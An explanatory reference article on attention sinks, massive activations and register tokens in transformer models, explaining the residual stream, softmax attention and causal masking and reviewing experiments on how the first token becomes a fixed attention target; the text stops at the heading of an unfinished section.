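# Attention sinks, massive activations and register tokens: do transformers keep persistent global state at particular positions?

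## What are attention sinks, massive activations and register tokens?

The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models and many image models. It splits its input into pieces (words and word fragments for text, small squares for images) and computes a list of numbers for each piece at each layer. In a trained transformer, a few pieces behave very differently from the rest. In many language models, the first piece of a text receives a large part of the attention from all later pieces, whatever it is, and a few of its numbers grow to thousands of times the usual size. Something similar happens to a few squares of plain background in large image models.

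Researchers discuss these oddities under the names attention sinks, massive activations and register tokens. One interpretation is that the model uses the odd positions to store information about the whole input for use across the model. Another is that they hold constants, much like fixed parameters, which carry no information about the particular text or image. Deciding between them requires some knowledge of how information moves inside a transformer.

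### Tokens, hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Many models place a special marker, the beginning-of-sequence or BOS token, before every text. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A token's vector at a given layer of a transformer is called its hidden state. Each number in the hidden state is an activation, and the slot it occupies is a channel. Vision transformers similarly turn each square patch of an image into a token, and most add a classification token, whose final hidden state is used to label the image.

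The hidden states pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on every token separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step that either block performs in current language models as

new hidden state = old hidden state + F(normalised old hidden state)

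where F stands for the block and normalisation rescales the vector to a standard length. The plus sign matters most here. A block adds to the hidden state and does not replace it, so at any depth the hidden state equals the original embedding plus everything that the blocks so far have contributed. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and layers exchange information by reading from it and adding to it. Whatever one layer writes stays there until another layer actively deletes it, for instance by adding its negative.

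Each token has its own residual stream. Feed-forward blocks process each position independently, while attention heads read the states of the current and preceding positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally. So if a position does serve as shared storage, attention has to move information into and out of it.

### Attention and the sum-to-one rule

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The head then scores how well the query of token i matches the key of token j:

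sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the values:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

When aᵢⱼ is large, token i "attends to" token j. A final matrix maps the output back to the size of the hidden state, and the block adds the result to token i's residual stream.

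Because of the denominator, the weights for each query in a head always sum to one, even when no key is relevant. For example, if a query has a score of −10 with each of four keys, each key still gets a weight of 0.25. The weights would be the same if all four scores were +10, because only the differences between scores matter.

Now let one key score well above the rest. In this invented example the fifth token of a text attends to itself and to the four tokens before it:

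| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Weight without the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 54.60 | 0.915 | – |
| Second | 1 | 2.72 | 0.046 | 0.534 |
| Third | 0 | 1.00 | 0.017 | 0.197 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1.00 | 0.017 | 0.197 |
| Fifth | −1 | 0.37 | 0.006 | 0.072 |

A lead of three points gives the first token more than nine tenths of the attention weight. Deleting that token increases the other weights almost twelvefold, even though the other tokens haven't changed.

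The attention weights alone do not determine what the head outputs, because the output also depends on the first token's value vector. If that vector is close to zero, the head adds very little to the residual stream. If it is large but the same for every text, the head adds nearly the same vector whatever the input, as a fixed bias parameter would. The heavy attention can transmit information about the text only if the value vector differs from one text to the next. All three cases look the same in a plot of attention weights, which is a large part of why the subject has been so contentious.

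### Causal masks, bidirectional attention and the key-value cache

Most large language models apply a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model does this by adding minus infinity to the score of every later token, which makes the exponential of that score zero. Every token can therefore attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself.

Vision transformers and some older language models have no causal mask. Their attention is bidirectional, so every token can attend to every other, and a patch in the corner of an image can collect information from all the rest. A background patch in a vision model and the first token of a text in a causally masked model may therefore look alike in an attention plot but differ in what information they can hold.

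The causal mask also saves computation when a model generates text. The model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, then generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token attends to everything before it. Earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, so their hidden states don't change as the text grows, and the model doesn't need to recompute them. It stores their keys and values, for every layer and head, in a key-value cache. For each new token, the model computes a query, key and value, adds the key and value to the cache, compares the query with the cached keys, and takes a weighted sum of the cached values.

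### How the three phenomena got their names

Researchers noticed heavy attention to apparently empty tokens before the current terms existed. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, a bidirectional language model from Google that marks the boundaries between passages with a separator token. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separators. If attention were spread evenly, a token that occurs twice in a 128-token passage would get about 1/64 of it.

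Clark and colleagues came to doubt that the separator stores information about its passage. If it did, heads computing the separator's own hidden state should attend broadly over the words. Instead, they put more than 90 per cent of their attention on the separators themselves. Heads with a recognisable function hinted at another explanation. In one head, direct objects attended to their verbs, while words that were not nouns mostly attended to the separator. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to separators also hardly affected the model's predictions. Clark and colleagues proposed that attending to the separator is a "no-op", something a head does when its function does not apply. They offered this as speculation, but the later debate followed similar lines.

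Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted language models to run on endless streams of text with a cache of limited size, and found that performance collapsed once the first tokens were dropped from the cache. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, heads in all but the bottom two layers attended heavily to the first token. They attributed this to the rule that a head's attention weights must sum to one, which forces the head to put attention it does not need on some token.

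In this report, an attention sink is a position that receives a large share of attention from many heads, regardless of what its token means. Some researchers define the term more narrowly. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also requires that the token contribute little information. That may well be true of most sinks, but making it part of the definition would decide in advance whether sinks store anything.

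The term "massive activations" comes from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The paper loosely defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. For a short sentence, one hidden-state matrix from Llama 2 7B had about 40,000 activations, of which at most four were massive. They were in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In another measurement on the same model, the largest activation reached 2,622, against a median of 0.2.

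A token that carries massive activations is called a spike token. These activations are very large values inside the token's hidden state, and they come mainly from early feed-forward blocks. Spike tokens are often also attention sinks, which are defined by the share of attention they receive from other tokens. Sinks can persist without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed the massive activations in models they trained by changing the normalisation, and the sinks remained.

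In a vision model, a register token is an extra token that belongs to no part of the image and gives the model a position free for internal use. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term to work on these models. In DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without labels, most patch tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100, but about 2 per cent exceeded 150. These outliers sat mainly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as uniform background. Darcet and colleagues hypothesised that large, well-trained models reuse such redundant patches to "store, process and retrieve global information". When they trained models with a few register tokens, the outliers disappeared from the patches. They credit the idea of adding extra tokens to Memory Transformers, a 2020 design for language tasks.

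In computing, a register is a small, fast storage cell, so the name suggests that register tokens store information. Sun, Chen and colleagues disputed that interpretation within a year. They found massive activations in vision transformers too, and argued that both these activations and registers act as biases that do not depend on the image. The two groups studied closely related models but reached nearly opposite conclusions about what these tokens are for.

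### Two kinds of persistence

Calling these positions "persistent" conflates two facts about transformers. The first, about depth, is that a value an early layer writes into the residual stream can survive through most of the later layers within a single forward pass, the computation that takes an input from the first layer to the last. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

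The other concerns time. When a language model generates a long answer, the keys and values of the first token remain in the cache, and the ten-thousandth token can attend to them just as the second could. In the standard design, nothing later in the text changes these cached keys and values.

A vision transformer that labels an image makes a single pass and generates no tokens, so state can persist only from layer to layer. Within that pass, bidirectional attention lets every layer add new information from the whole image to the same token. This makes the state easier to update than a language model's, though it doesn't last as long.

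### Four tests for stored state

A constant can persist, so persistence does not show that a position stores anything. This reference uses its own four tests, listed below, for the stronger claim that a position does store something. They are not an established standard.

1. Variation: does the content of the position change with the input?
2. Outside information: does the position hold information that came from other tokens or patches, beyond its own identity and place?
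3. Use: does later computation depend on that information?
4. Rewriting: can the model replace or update the content as the computation goes on?

Each test rules out something that could be mistaken for storage. A fixed bias vector fails the test of variation, even if the model depends on it. An ordinary word token varies with the input because the word varies, so the second test requires information from elsewhere. Leftover traces that nothing reads fail the test of use. The fourth test separates a record written once from working state in the ordinary sense, like a running total that a program keeps changing. A position that passes only the first three tests would still be a limited kind of memory.

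Most of this has precedents. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, review how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. They distinguish states that carry information, states whose information is useful or in a usable format, and states that a system actually uses. On the most permissive view in their review, any non-constant function of the data represents the data. This view is close to the test of variation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a stricter proposal by Harding (2023), which requires a pattern of activations to carry information that the system uses for the task at hand.

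Testing whether a model uses a hidden state requires an intervention. In activation patching, researchers run the model on one input, overwrite a chosen hidden state with a substitute, and let the computation continue. The meaning of the result depends on the substitute. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) list several options, including a vector of zeros, an average over many inputs and the state from a different input. They warn that zeros can push the model into conditions it never meets in normal operation.

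That warning is important for sinks. If zeroing a position wrecks the output, the model needs something there, but it could be either a constant or a memory. Replacing the content with its average across inputs is a better test, because it keeps what is common to all inputs and removes what is specific to one. If the model runs as well on the average, it was not relying on specific content, at least for the tasks the researchers measured. However, other components sometimes compensate for an intervention, so a small effect can understate how much the model normally uses a state.

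### Decodable information and used information

Much of the evidence for storage comes from linear probes. To build one, researchers run a model on many inputs, collect the hidden states at some position and layer, and train a linear classifier on them to predict a property of the input, such as the type of object in a picture. If the classifier succeeds on inputs it wasn't trained on, the property is decodable from that position.

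This kind of success is relevant to the first two tests, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information. Training tunes the probe's weights to whatever direction in the hidden state separates the classes. The model's later blocks read the hidden state through different weights, which may ignore that direction. A probe can also score well partly by learning the task itself. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a common check for this, the control task, in which researchers assign random labels to word types and measure how well a probe can memorise them.

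A counting experiment shows that the information a probe can read from a token's state can differ from the information the model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count squares and rectangles in simple images. In the final layers, a probe on a patch containing an object could predict the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing that patch's state with its state from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes on object patches were much less accurate, but the same replacement could change the answer from one to two or from two to one. A probe could also read the count from the classification token several layers before the first layer at which replacing its state had any effect.

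This was one small model on an artificial task. The late-layer result is also partly due to the architecture. The model takes its answer from the classification token, so after the last attention block, information in the patches can't affect the output, even if a probe can detect it. The same is true of an outlier patch after the last attention block of any vision transformer that takes its answer from the classification token alone.

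Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a similar gap in two-layer models that learned to close nested brackets correctly. Probes could read the depth of nesting from the residual stream, but removing the directions that the probes had found barely changed performance. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a randomly chosen link. However, further interventions on queries and keys showed that the depth directions did help determine where the model attended. A model may therefore still use a direction even if removing it does no damage, particularly when the model has other routes to the same answer.

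## How does a token come to carry a massive activation and draw attention?

The first token of a text enters a causal language model with a hidden state of ordinary size and acquires massive activations within a few layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced this process in open Llama and Qwen models. In their account, the step that makes the token a steady target for attention also shrinks everything else in its hidden state, which matters for whether the token can store information.

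### Injection, transport and cancellation

Massive activations rise abruptly, stay level for most of the network and then vanish. One or two early feed-forward blocks, called "step-up blocks", cause the rise by writing extreme values into a few channels of the spike token. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately, and its step-up block is number 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer. In Qwen3 8B, it is number 14 of 72.

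No block has to maintain the spike while it stays level across the middle blocks, because a value in the residual stream remains there until some block cancels it. The middle blocks also write to the spike channels, but their contributions are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the spike. Near the end of the network, one or a few "step-down blocks" cancel the spike by writing nearly the same values with the opposite sign. This happens in block 62 of Llama 2 7B and in blocks 70 and 72 of Qwen3 8B.

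### The amplifying block

In most current language models, the normalised copy x that a block reads comes from a rule called RMSNorm, which rescales a hidden state h with d channels to a length of √d:

x = √d · h / ‖h‖

A learned factor for each channel usually follows. The feed-forward block then combines three weight matrices:

F(x) = W_down [ SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ]

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is almost exactly z when z is large and positive, and almost zero when z is large and negative. When z is large and positive, the block therefore approximately multiplies two linear functions of x, so its output can grow with the square of its input.

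For the spike tokens of Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU changes its input very little. If SiLU(z) is replaced by z, the output in channel k becomes a quadratic form:

F(x)ₖ ≈ xᵀ Sₖ x

The symmetric matrix Sₖ depends only on the block's weights. In the spike channels of the step-up block it is unusually large, and one of its eigenvalues, λₖ, is orders of magnitude bigger than the rest. With s as the unit eigenvector for λₖ, and θ as the angle between s and x,

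F(x)ₖ ≈ λₖ (s · x)² = λₖ d cos²θ

The last step follows from the normalisation: x has length √d, so s · x = √d cos θ, and squaring gives d cos²θ. (The preprint prints this line as λ√d cos θ, without the square.)

The block is very selective because its output grows with the square of a token's cosine with s. With d = 4,096, a token with a cosine of 0.05 gets an output of about 10λₖ, while one with a cosine of 0.5 gets 1,024λₖ. The spike channels share nearly the same s, so they rise together, in ratios fixed by their eigenvalues.

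*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption about SiLU in six models, and only Llama 2 7B came close to meeting it. Under the assumption, the cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output should be near 1, but in QwQ-32B it was 0.30. The paper also showed that the quadratic growth doesn't depend on the assumption. If one input channel has a large value c, SiLU passes on the units whose gate weight for that channel has the same sign as c and cuts the others to nearly zero. The remaining products still grow with c².

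In each of the six models, Mao and colleagues found a single input channel that distinguished the spike token from the others. In Llama-3.2-1B, it is channel 894 of 2,048. For one sequence of five random tokens, the first token's value in this channel was 8.8, and none of the others exceeded 1.03. When they then fed the block random vectors, moving the largest entry into channel 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into channel 0 or 1742 did not.

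A single channel is also a direction, so this account agrees with the quadratic form to the extent that s points along that channel's axis. However, a further experiment suggests that the channel doesn't act alone. Mao and colleagues overwrote its value for the first token in each of ten sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The average share stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upwards. That range includes zero, an ordinary value for other tokens, so removing the channel's large value did not disrupt the sink. Strongly negative values did disrupt it. Below about −7.5, the share settled at 0.46 and the massive activations disappeared.

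*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also locates the jump in one layer, the seventh in Qwen3-4B. It emphasises the learned factors in the normalisation before the feed-forward block more than Sun, Canziani and colleagues do. The first token has more of its magnitude in channels with large factors, so it leaves the normalisation larger than the other tokens, and the feed-forward block amplifies it further. Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold the same factors into the weight matrices that follow, which is mathematically equivalent, so the two accounts differ mostly in where they count the factors' effect.

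Massive activations don't always seem to originate in a single layer. Qwen2.5 7B has two step-up blocks, and some tokens spike much later than the first step-up block. *Mind the Spike* (2026) examines models that were adapted from language models to read images. In one example, a text token developed a massive activation at block 6, while an image token developed one in the same channel only at block 16.

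### How the network singles out the first token

The causal mask provides a way to produce the input along s that the amplifier needs. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block reduces to a fixed linear map of its normalised state, whereas later tokens normally receive a mixture of several value vectors. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this fixed map steers almost any token towards s. They tried every vocabulary item as the first token in seven models, and between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of items spiked. The same items rarely spiked at later positions. Most of the items that did not spike as the first token were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training.

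Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, offer a simple model of what mixing does. Suppose all value vectors have length one and share a common component of size α, and their remaining parts point in random directions. If a token gives weight pⱼ to token j, the expected squared length of its attention output is

α² + (1 − α²) Σⱼ pⱼ²

For the first token, the sum of squared attention weights is 1, so the expected squared length is 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, the sum is 0.1, and with α² = 0.5 the expected squared length falls to 0.55 because the random parts partly cancel. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at index 64, but the second token still had 0.82, so length alone would be a weak signal for telling the first two tokens apart. Peng and colleagues also stress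 that an unmixed output keeps a more consistent direction across texts, which feed-forward blocks can amplify.

If a token becomes a sink because it takes in no information from other tokens, this should also happen at positions other than the first. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) forced the sixteenth token of a text to attend only to itself in every layer. They measured the sink ratio, the share of all heads that give a position more than 30 per cent of the attention on average. For the sixteenth token, it rose from 0.7 to 84 per cent in Llama 2 7B and from zero to 51 per cent in Qwen2-7B. The effect was much smaller in Mistral 7B, where the ratio rose from 4 to 15 per cent.

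The same researchers tested the main rival explanation, position encoding. Their models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. When they gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position, the sink ratio in Llama 2 7B fell from 93.1 to 92.7 per cent. This rules out only the rotation of that key, so the rotation of the queries could still play some part.

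Repeating a word in the input is enough to trigger the mechanism that draws attention to the first token. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that copies of a repeated word such as "the" drew about as much attention in the middle layers of Llama 2 as the first token of a normal sentence. They traced both effects to the same parts of the model. The first attention layer separates the first token from the rest, and a small set of feed-forward neurons then raises its norm. One neuron in the first feed-forward block perfectly separated the two groups. Setting the responsible neurons to zero gave evidence that they contribute to both the sink and the high norms of the repeated tokens.

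RoPE doesn't rotate value vectors, so copies of one token have the same value vector v in the first layer. Attention weights sum to one, so any weighted average of these copies is also v. A token preceded only by copies of itself therefore gets the same attention output as it would at the first position, and later blocks receive the same input for it in both cases.

Kiya and colleagues confirmed this with sequences of 64 identical tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position. When the researchers inserted one different token near the start, the massive activations appeared at the positions before it and faded after it. Three of their five models behaved this way consistently, while in Mistral 7B and Pythia 1B the result depended on the tokens chosen.

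In the fully uniform sequences, attention was spread over many positions, even though all of them had massive activations. When dozens of keys attract attention equally, none can take most of it. A massive activation helps create a sink only if few other tokens carry one.

Full stops and line breaks can reach the same state in another way. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, these tokens' embeddings line up with the normalisation's learned factors, which makes their normalised states unusually large. In many early-layer heads, such a token then attends mainly to itself, whatever comes before it. Unlike the first token, it has earlier tokens to attend to, but they contribute little to its attention output.

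### What normalisation does to the rest of the hidden state

A numerical example illustrates how a spike affects the other channels. Suppose a model has 4,096 channels, so √d = 64. An ordinary token has values of about 0.5 in every channel, ignoring signs. A spike token has the same values except in two channels, which hold 1,500 and 500.

| | Ordinary token | Spike token |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the hidden state | 32 | 1,581 |
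| Scaling factor (64 divided by length) | 2 | 0.040 |
| Spike entries after normalisation | – | 60.7 and 20.2 |
| Other entries after normalisation | 1.0 | 0.020 |

RMSNorm shrinks the spikes, since no entry can exceed 64 before the learned factors apply. It also makes the other 4,094 entries about fifty times smaller than in an ordinary token. Those entries together account for only 0.04 per cent of the squared length, so two tokens with the same spikes but unrelated ordinary entries would have a cosine similarity of 0.9996. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the states of different spike tokens varied before the step-up block and had similarities close to 1 after it.

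Normalisation produces a copy for the next block to read and leaves the ordinary entries in the residual stream at 0.5, so whatever they encode can survive the whole plateau. But every block along the way reads that information at a fiftieth of the usual strength, next to two enormous values that are the same for every text.

Learned weights could restore part of the signal. A head's value matrix might put almost no weight on the two spike channels, so that the value vector depends only on the ordinary entries. The learned factors in the normalisation could also scale down the spike channels. However, neither can enlarge the ordinary entries for the spike token alone, because the same weights apply to every token.

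The attention weight partly offsets this. If a head gives the spike token 90 per cent of its attention, the ordinary entries reach the output with a strength of 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. An ordinary token would contribute as much with about 2 per cent of the attention. This contribution is small but not zero, and Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found heads in Qwen-2.5-3B whose output depends on which token comes first.

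Once the step-down blocks have cancelled the spikes, the ordinary entries return to full strength, but hardly any of the network is left to use them. Llama 2 7B has one attention block after its step-down block, and Qwen3 8B has none after its last step-down block.

### From a fixed key to a sink

A head computes each token's key from its normalised state. For the spike token in the example, the key is roughly 60.7 times the key weights of one channel plus 20.2 times those of the other. Both sets of weights are fixed parameters, so the key is nearly the same for every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of spike tokens occupy only one or two of the dimensions available to a head.

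Training can then adapt the head's queries to this constant key. In a sink head, typical queries lie closer to the spike token's key than to ordinary keys, so the spike token consistently gets higher attention scores. In other heads, the queries are not consistently closer to the spike token's key, and attention depends on what the tokens are. The same spike token can therefore be a sink in one head but not in another.

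This explanation predicts that heads need enough dimensions to keep the constant key apart from the ordinary ones. To test it, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The share of heads with a sink was 4.1 per cent when each head had 8 dimensions and 46.0 per cent when each had the standard 128. The model with smaller heads was also worse at prediction, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of geometry.

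### Spikes without sinks, and sinks without spikes

Other models in the same series each differed by a single choice of normalisation or training. In the results below, the sink ratio counts heads with a sink anywhere in the first half of a 64-token text. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
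| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with input normalised for queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Linear feed-forward blocks | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| No training loss before position 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sandwich normalisation adds a second normalisation at the end of each block, which limits what any one block can write into the residual stream. This reduced the largest activation by 86 per cent, to 520, but the sink ratio hardly changed. Because 520 is still massive by the usual definition, the variant below it in the table is a cleaner test of whether sinks can occur without massive activations. Its largest activation was 92, and 42.0 per cent of heads still had a sink. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that squashes each entry separately, so a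 large entry cannot shrink the others. That model had more sinks than the standard one and also used the first token as a steady reference point.

The quadratic amplifier is not essential either. Linear feed-forward blocks cannot square anything, yet activations of 688 built up gradually over several layers.

The last two rows show the opposite pattern, in which the largest activation grew while the sink ratio fell. The activation tripled without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and grew tenfold when the model received no training signal for the first 1,024 positions. In the second case the sink ratio dropped to 13.0 per cent, but this figure calls for some caution because a 64-token test text lies entirely within the range that the model never learned to predict. A gate that lets each head scale down its own output removed nearly all of both phenomena.

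Timing also suggests that a spike in activation does not always start the sink. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) recorded the first layer at which at least half of the heads gave the first token more than 30 per cent of their attention. In Qwen3, 10 prompts reached this point at layer 3 and 40 at layer 7, but activation spiked at layer 6 in both groups. The spike therefore cannot have started the sink in the 10 early prompts, though it may have helped to maintain it later.

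GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, produces the same result with different components. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, and each of its heads adds a learned bias b to every query. Every attention score therefore contains the term b · kⱼ, which raises or lowers token j's score by the same amount for all queries. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) showed that the first feed-forward block turns the vector for the first position into massive values in three channels. The key matrices then convert those values into a key that aligns with b.

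They intervened on each part of this circuit and measured the attention that remained on the first position:

| Intervention | Attention kept |
|---|---|
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 99.7% |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 3.0% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 44.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 50.3% |
| Zero the key weights for the three massive channels | 65.2% |
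| Zero the key weights for three random channels | 100.0% |

In this model, a token becomes a sink almost entirely because of its position, and its identity is irrelevant. But many models that lack a query bias, position vectors or even feed-forward blocks still form sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training builds sinks from whatever components an architecture provides. That fits the seven-billion-parameter experiments, where blocking the route through massive activations left the sinks in place.

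### Does the first position or the BOS token set it off?

In models that place a BOS token before every text, that token normally occupies the first position, and researchers disagree about whether the token or the position matters. The vocabulary test suggests that position matters, since almost any token spikes when it comes first. Ruscio and colleagues conclude instead that the sink depends on the token. When they moved BOS from position 0 to position 8, the head that attended to it most gave it 0.92 of its attention in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral 7B. When they replaced BOS with a random uncommon token, the head that attended most to position 0 in the Llama model gave it less than 0.05.

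In their own data, with BOS at position 8, the ordinary token now at position 0 in Llama-3.2-1B still drew 0.59 of the attention of its strongest head. If only BOS could trigger a sink, that token should have drawn almost no attention.

Kiya and colleagues ran a similar test by swapping BOS with the sixteenth token. In Llama 2 7B, 92 per cent of heads still had a sink at the first position and 76 per cent had one at the relocated BOS, with some heads counted in both figures. In Mistral 7B the figures were 17 and 64 per cent. Being first or being BOS is enough to make a token a sink in the Llama model, while Mistral depends mainly on BOS.

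Removing BOS shows where in the network each trigger acts. When Peng and colleagues removed it in Llama-3.2-1B, the average sink ratio from the third layer on barely changed, falling from 91.5 to 90.9 per cent. Their averages over different ranges of layers imply that, with BOS, about 64 per cent of heads in the first layer and nearly all heads in the second had a sink at position 0, while no heads in either layer did without it.

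BOS has a fixed embedding that heads can recognise immediately, whereas the network needs about two layers to build a sink from position alone. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found a matching pattern in three models of about one billion parameters. The first two layers had no head focused on the first token at any of the ten points sampled during training. One of the three models, Pythia 1B, doesn't put a BOS token before its texts.

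This makes the value below 0.05 that Ruscio and colleagues report for Llama-3.2-1B hard to accept as a general result. Mao and colleagues gave the same model random tokens without BOS, and the first token still developed massive activations. Ruscio and colleagues do not state which layer they measured, but a measurement in the first two layers would explain the low value.

The difference between models may go back to how training texts were packed together. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trained small models of about 120 million parameters under several arrangements, then tested each with and without BOS at the start:

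| Arrangement in training | Sink ratio with BOS | Sink ratio without BOS | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a marker between documents | 65.1% | 65.2% | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| BOS before each document, with attention kept inside the document | 83.3% | 50.2% | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| BOS always first in the training sequence | 90.8% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |

A model trained with BOS always in first place relies on it completely. If BOS is removed, the sink disappears and the model's predictions become almost useless. A model trained with various tokens in first place learns to use the position instead, and a model trained with an intermediate arrangement relies partly on BOS and partly on position.

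This could reconcile most of the conflicting results. The Llama models behave like the middle arrangement, where BOS strengthens the sink but the first position can produce one without it. Barbero and colleagues cite the Llama 3 report as a source for keeping attention inside each document. Long documents may have run over from one training sequence into the next, though this is a conjecture about Meta's data. If they did, some sequences would have begun with an ordinary token, and the model would have had a reason to learn to produce a sink from position alone.

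Mistral 7B fits this pattern less well. Like the small models trained with BOS always in first place, it loses its first-position sink when BOS is absent, with Peng and colleagues measuring a fall from 87.5 to 1.9 per cent. Yet its predictions did not collapse, and its loss on texts of up to 64 tokens improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, which limits each token to a recent stretch of text. In long training texts, later tokens cannot attend directly to the first one, so they think the model never developed a positional sink and learned other ways to serve the same function. Training otherwise identical models with and without a sliding window, under each of the three packing arrangements, would show whether the window or the packing is responsible.

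## What can the first token know about the text that follows it?

The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its hidden state in every layer depends only on its own identity. This follows from the model's equations, whether BOS or the first position triggers the sink.

### Why the first token's state is fixed in advance

Number the positions from 0. At position 0 the softmax has only one term, so the attention weight is

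a₀₀ = exp(s₀₀) / exp(s₀₀) = 1

whatever the score s₀₀ may be. The query and key have no effect, and each head simply outputs the token's own value vector. Let h₀ be the hidden state that enters a layer at position 0, N the normalisation, and W_V and W_O the value and output matrices of all heads together. The layer then computes

u₀ = h₀ + W_O W_V N(h₀)

h₀′ = u₀ + F(N(u₀))

where F is the feed-forward block and h₀′ is the state that enters the next layer. No other token's state appears on the right-hand side of either line. Ruscio and colleagues give a condensed form of this update and describe the resulting sequence of states as a closed dynamical system.

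The first layer receives the token's embedding, plus a fixed position vector in models such as GPT-2. If a layer's input at the first position depends only on the first token, so does its output there, and by induction this holds at every layer. Each layer computes the first token's key and value from that input, so they also depend only on the first token. RoPE doesn't change this, because its rotation angle at position 0 is always zero.

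In a causal model that starts every text with BOS, the keys and values cached at position 0 are the same in every conversation, so they hold no information about the text that follows. Running the model on BOS alone produces the same keys and values. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limitation by editing the attention mask so that BOS can attend to the prompt.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *IntactKV*, used the constancy of the first token's keys and values to improve quantised models, whose weights are rounded to a few bits to save memory, which introduces errors. They ran the original model once on BOS, saved the keys and values, and loaded them into the quantised model as the start of every input. For LLaMA-7B with simple rounding to three bits, this reduced perplexity on web text from 9.15 to 8.52, compared with 7.36 for the original model. They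 also trained the saved keys and values as additional parameters, which suits a bias because the same numbers must work for every input.

Ruscio and colleagues tested directly whether the state at position 0 is constant, using eight prompts that began with BOS and then differed. In Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral 7B, the standard deviation across prompts at position 0 was exactly zero at every layer they measured, while the state at position 1 varied. In the Llama model, the length of the constant state grew from 1.1 at the embedding to about 594 at layer 5, so the constant state includes the spike. The equations require this constancy, so the test only confirms that the software follows them.

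*KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) lists the conditions under which any cached opening is identical: the same weights, the same complete sequence of tokens up to that point, the same position numbering and RoPE settings, and the same mask. Even then, software may order its arithmetic differently from one run to the next, which can change the rounding slightly.

### Two prompts and a chat template

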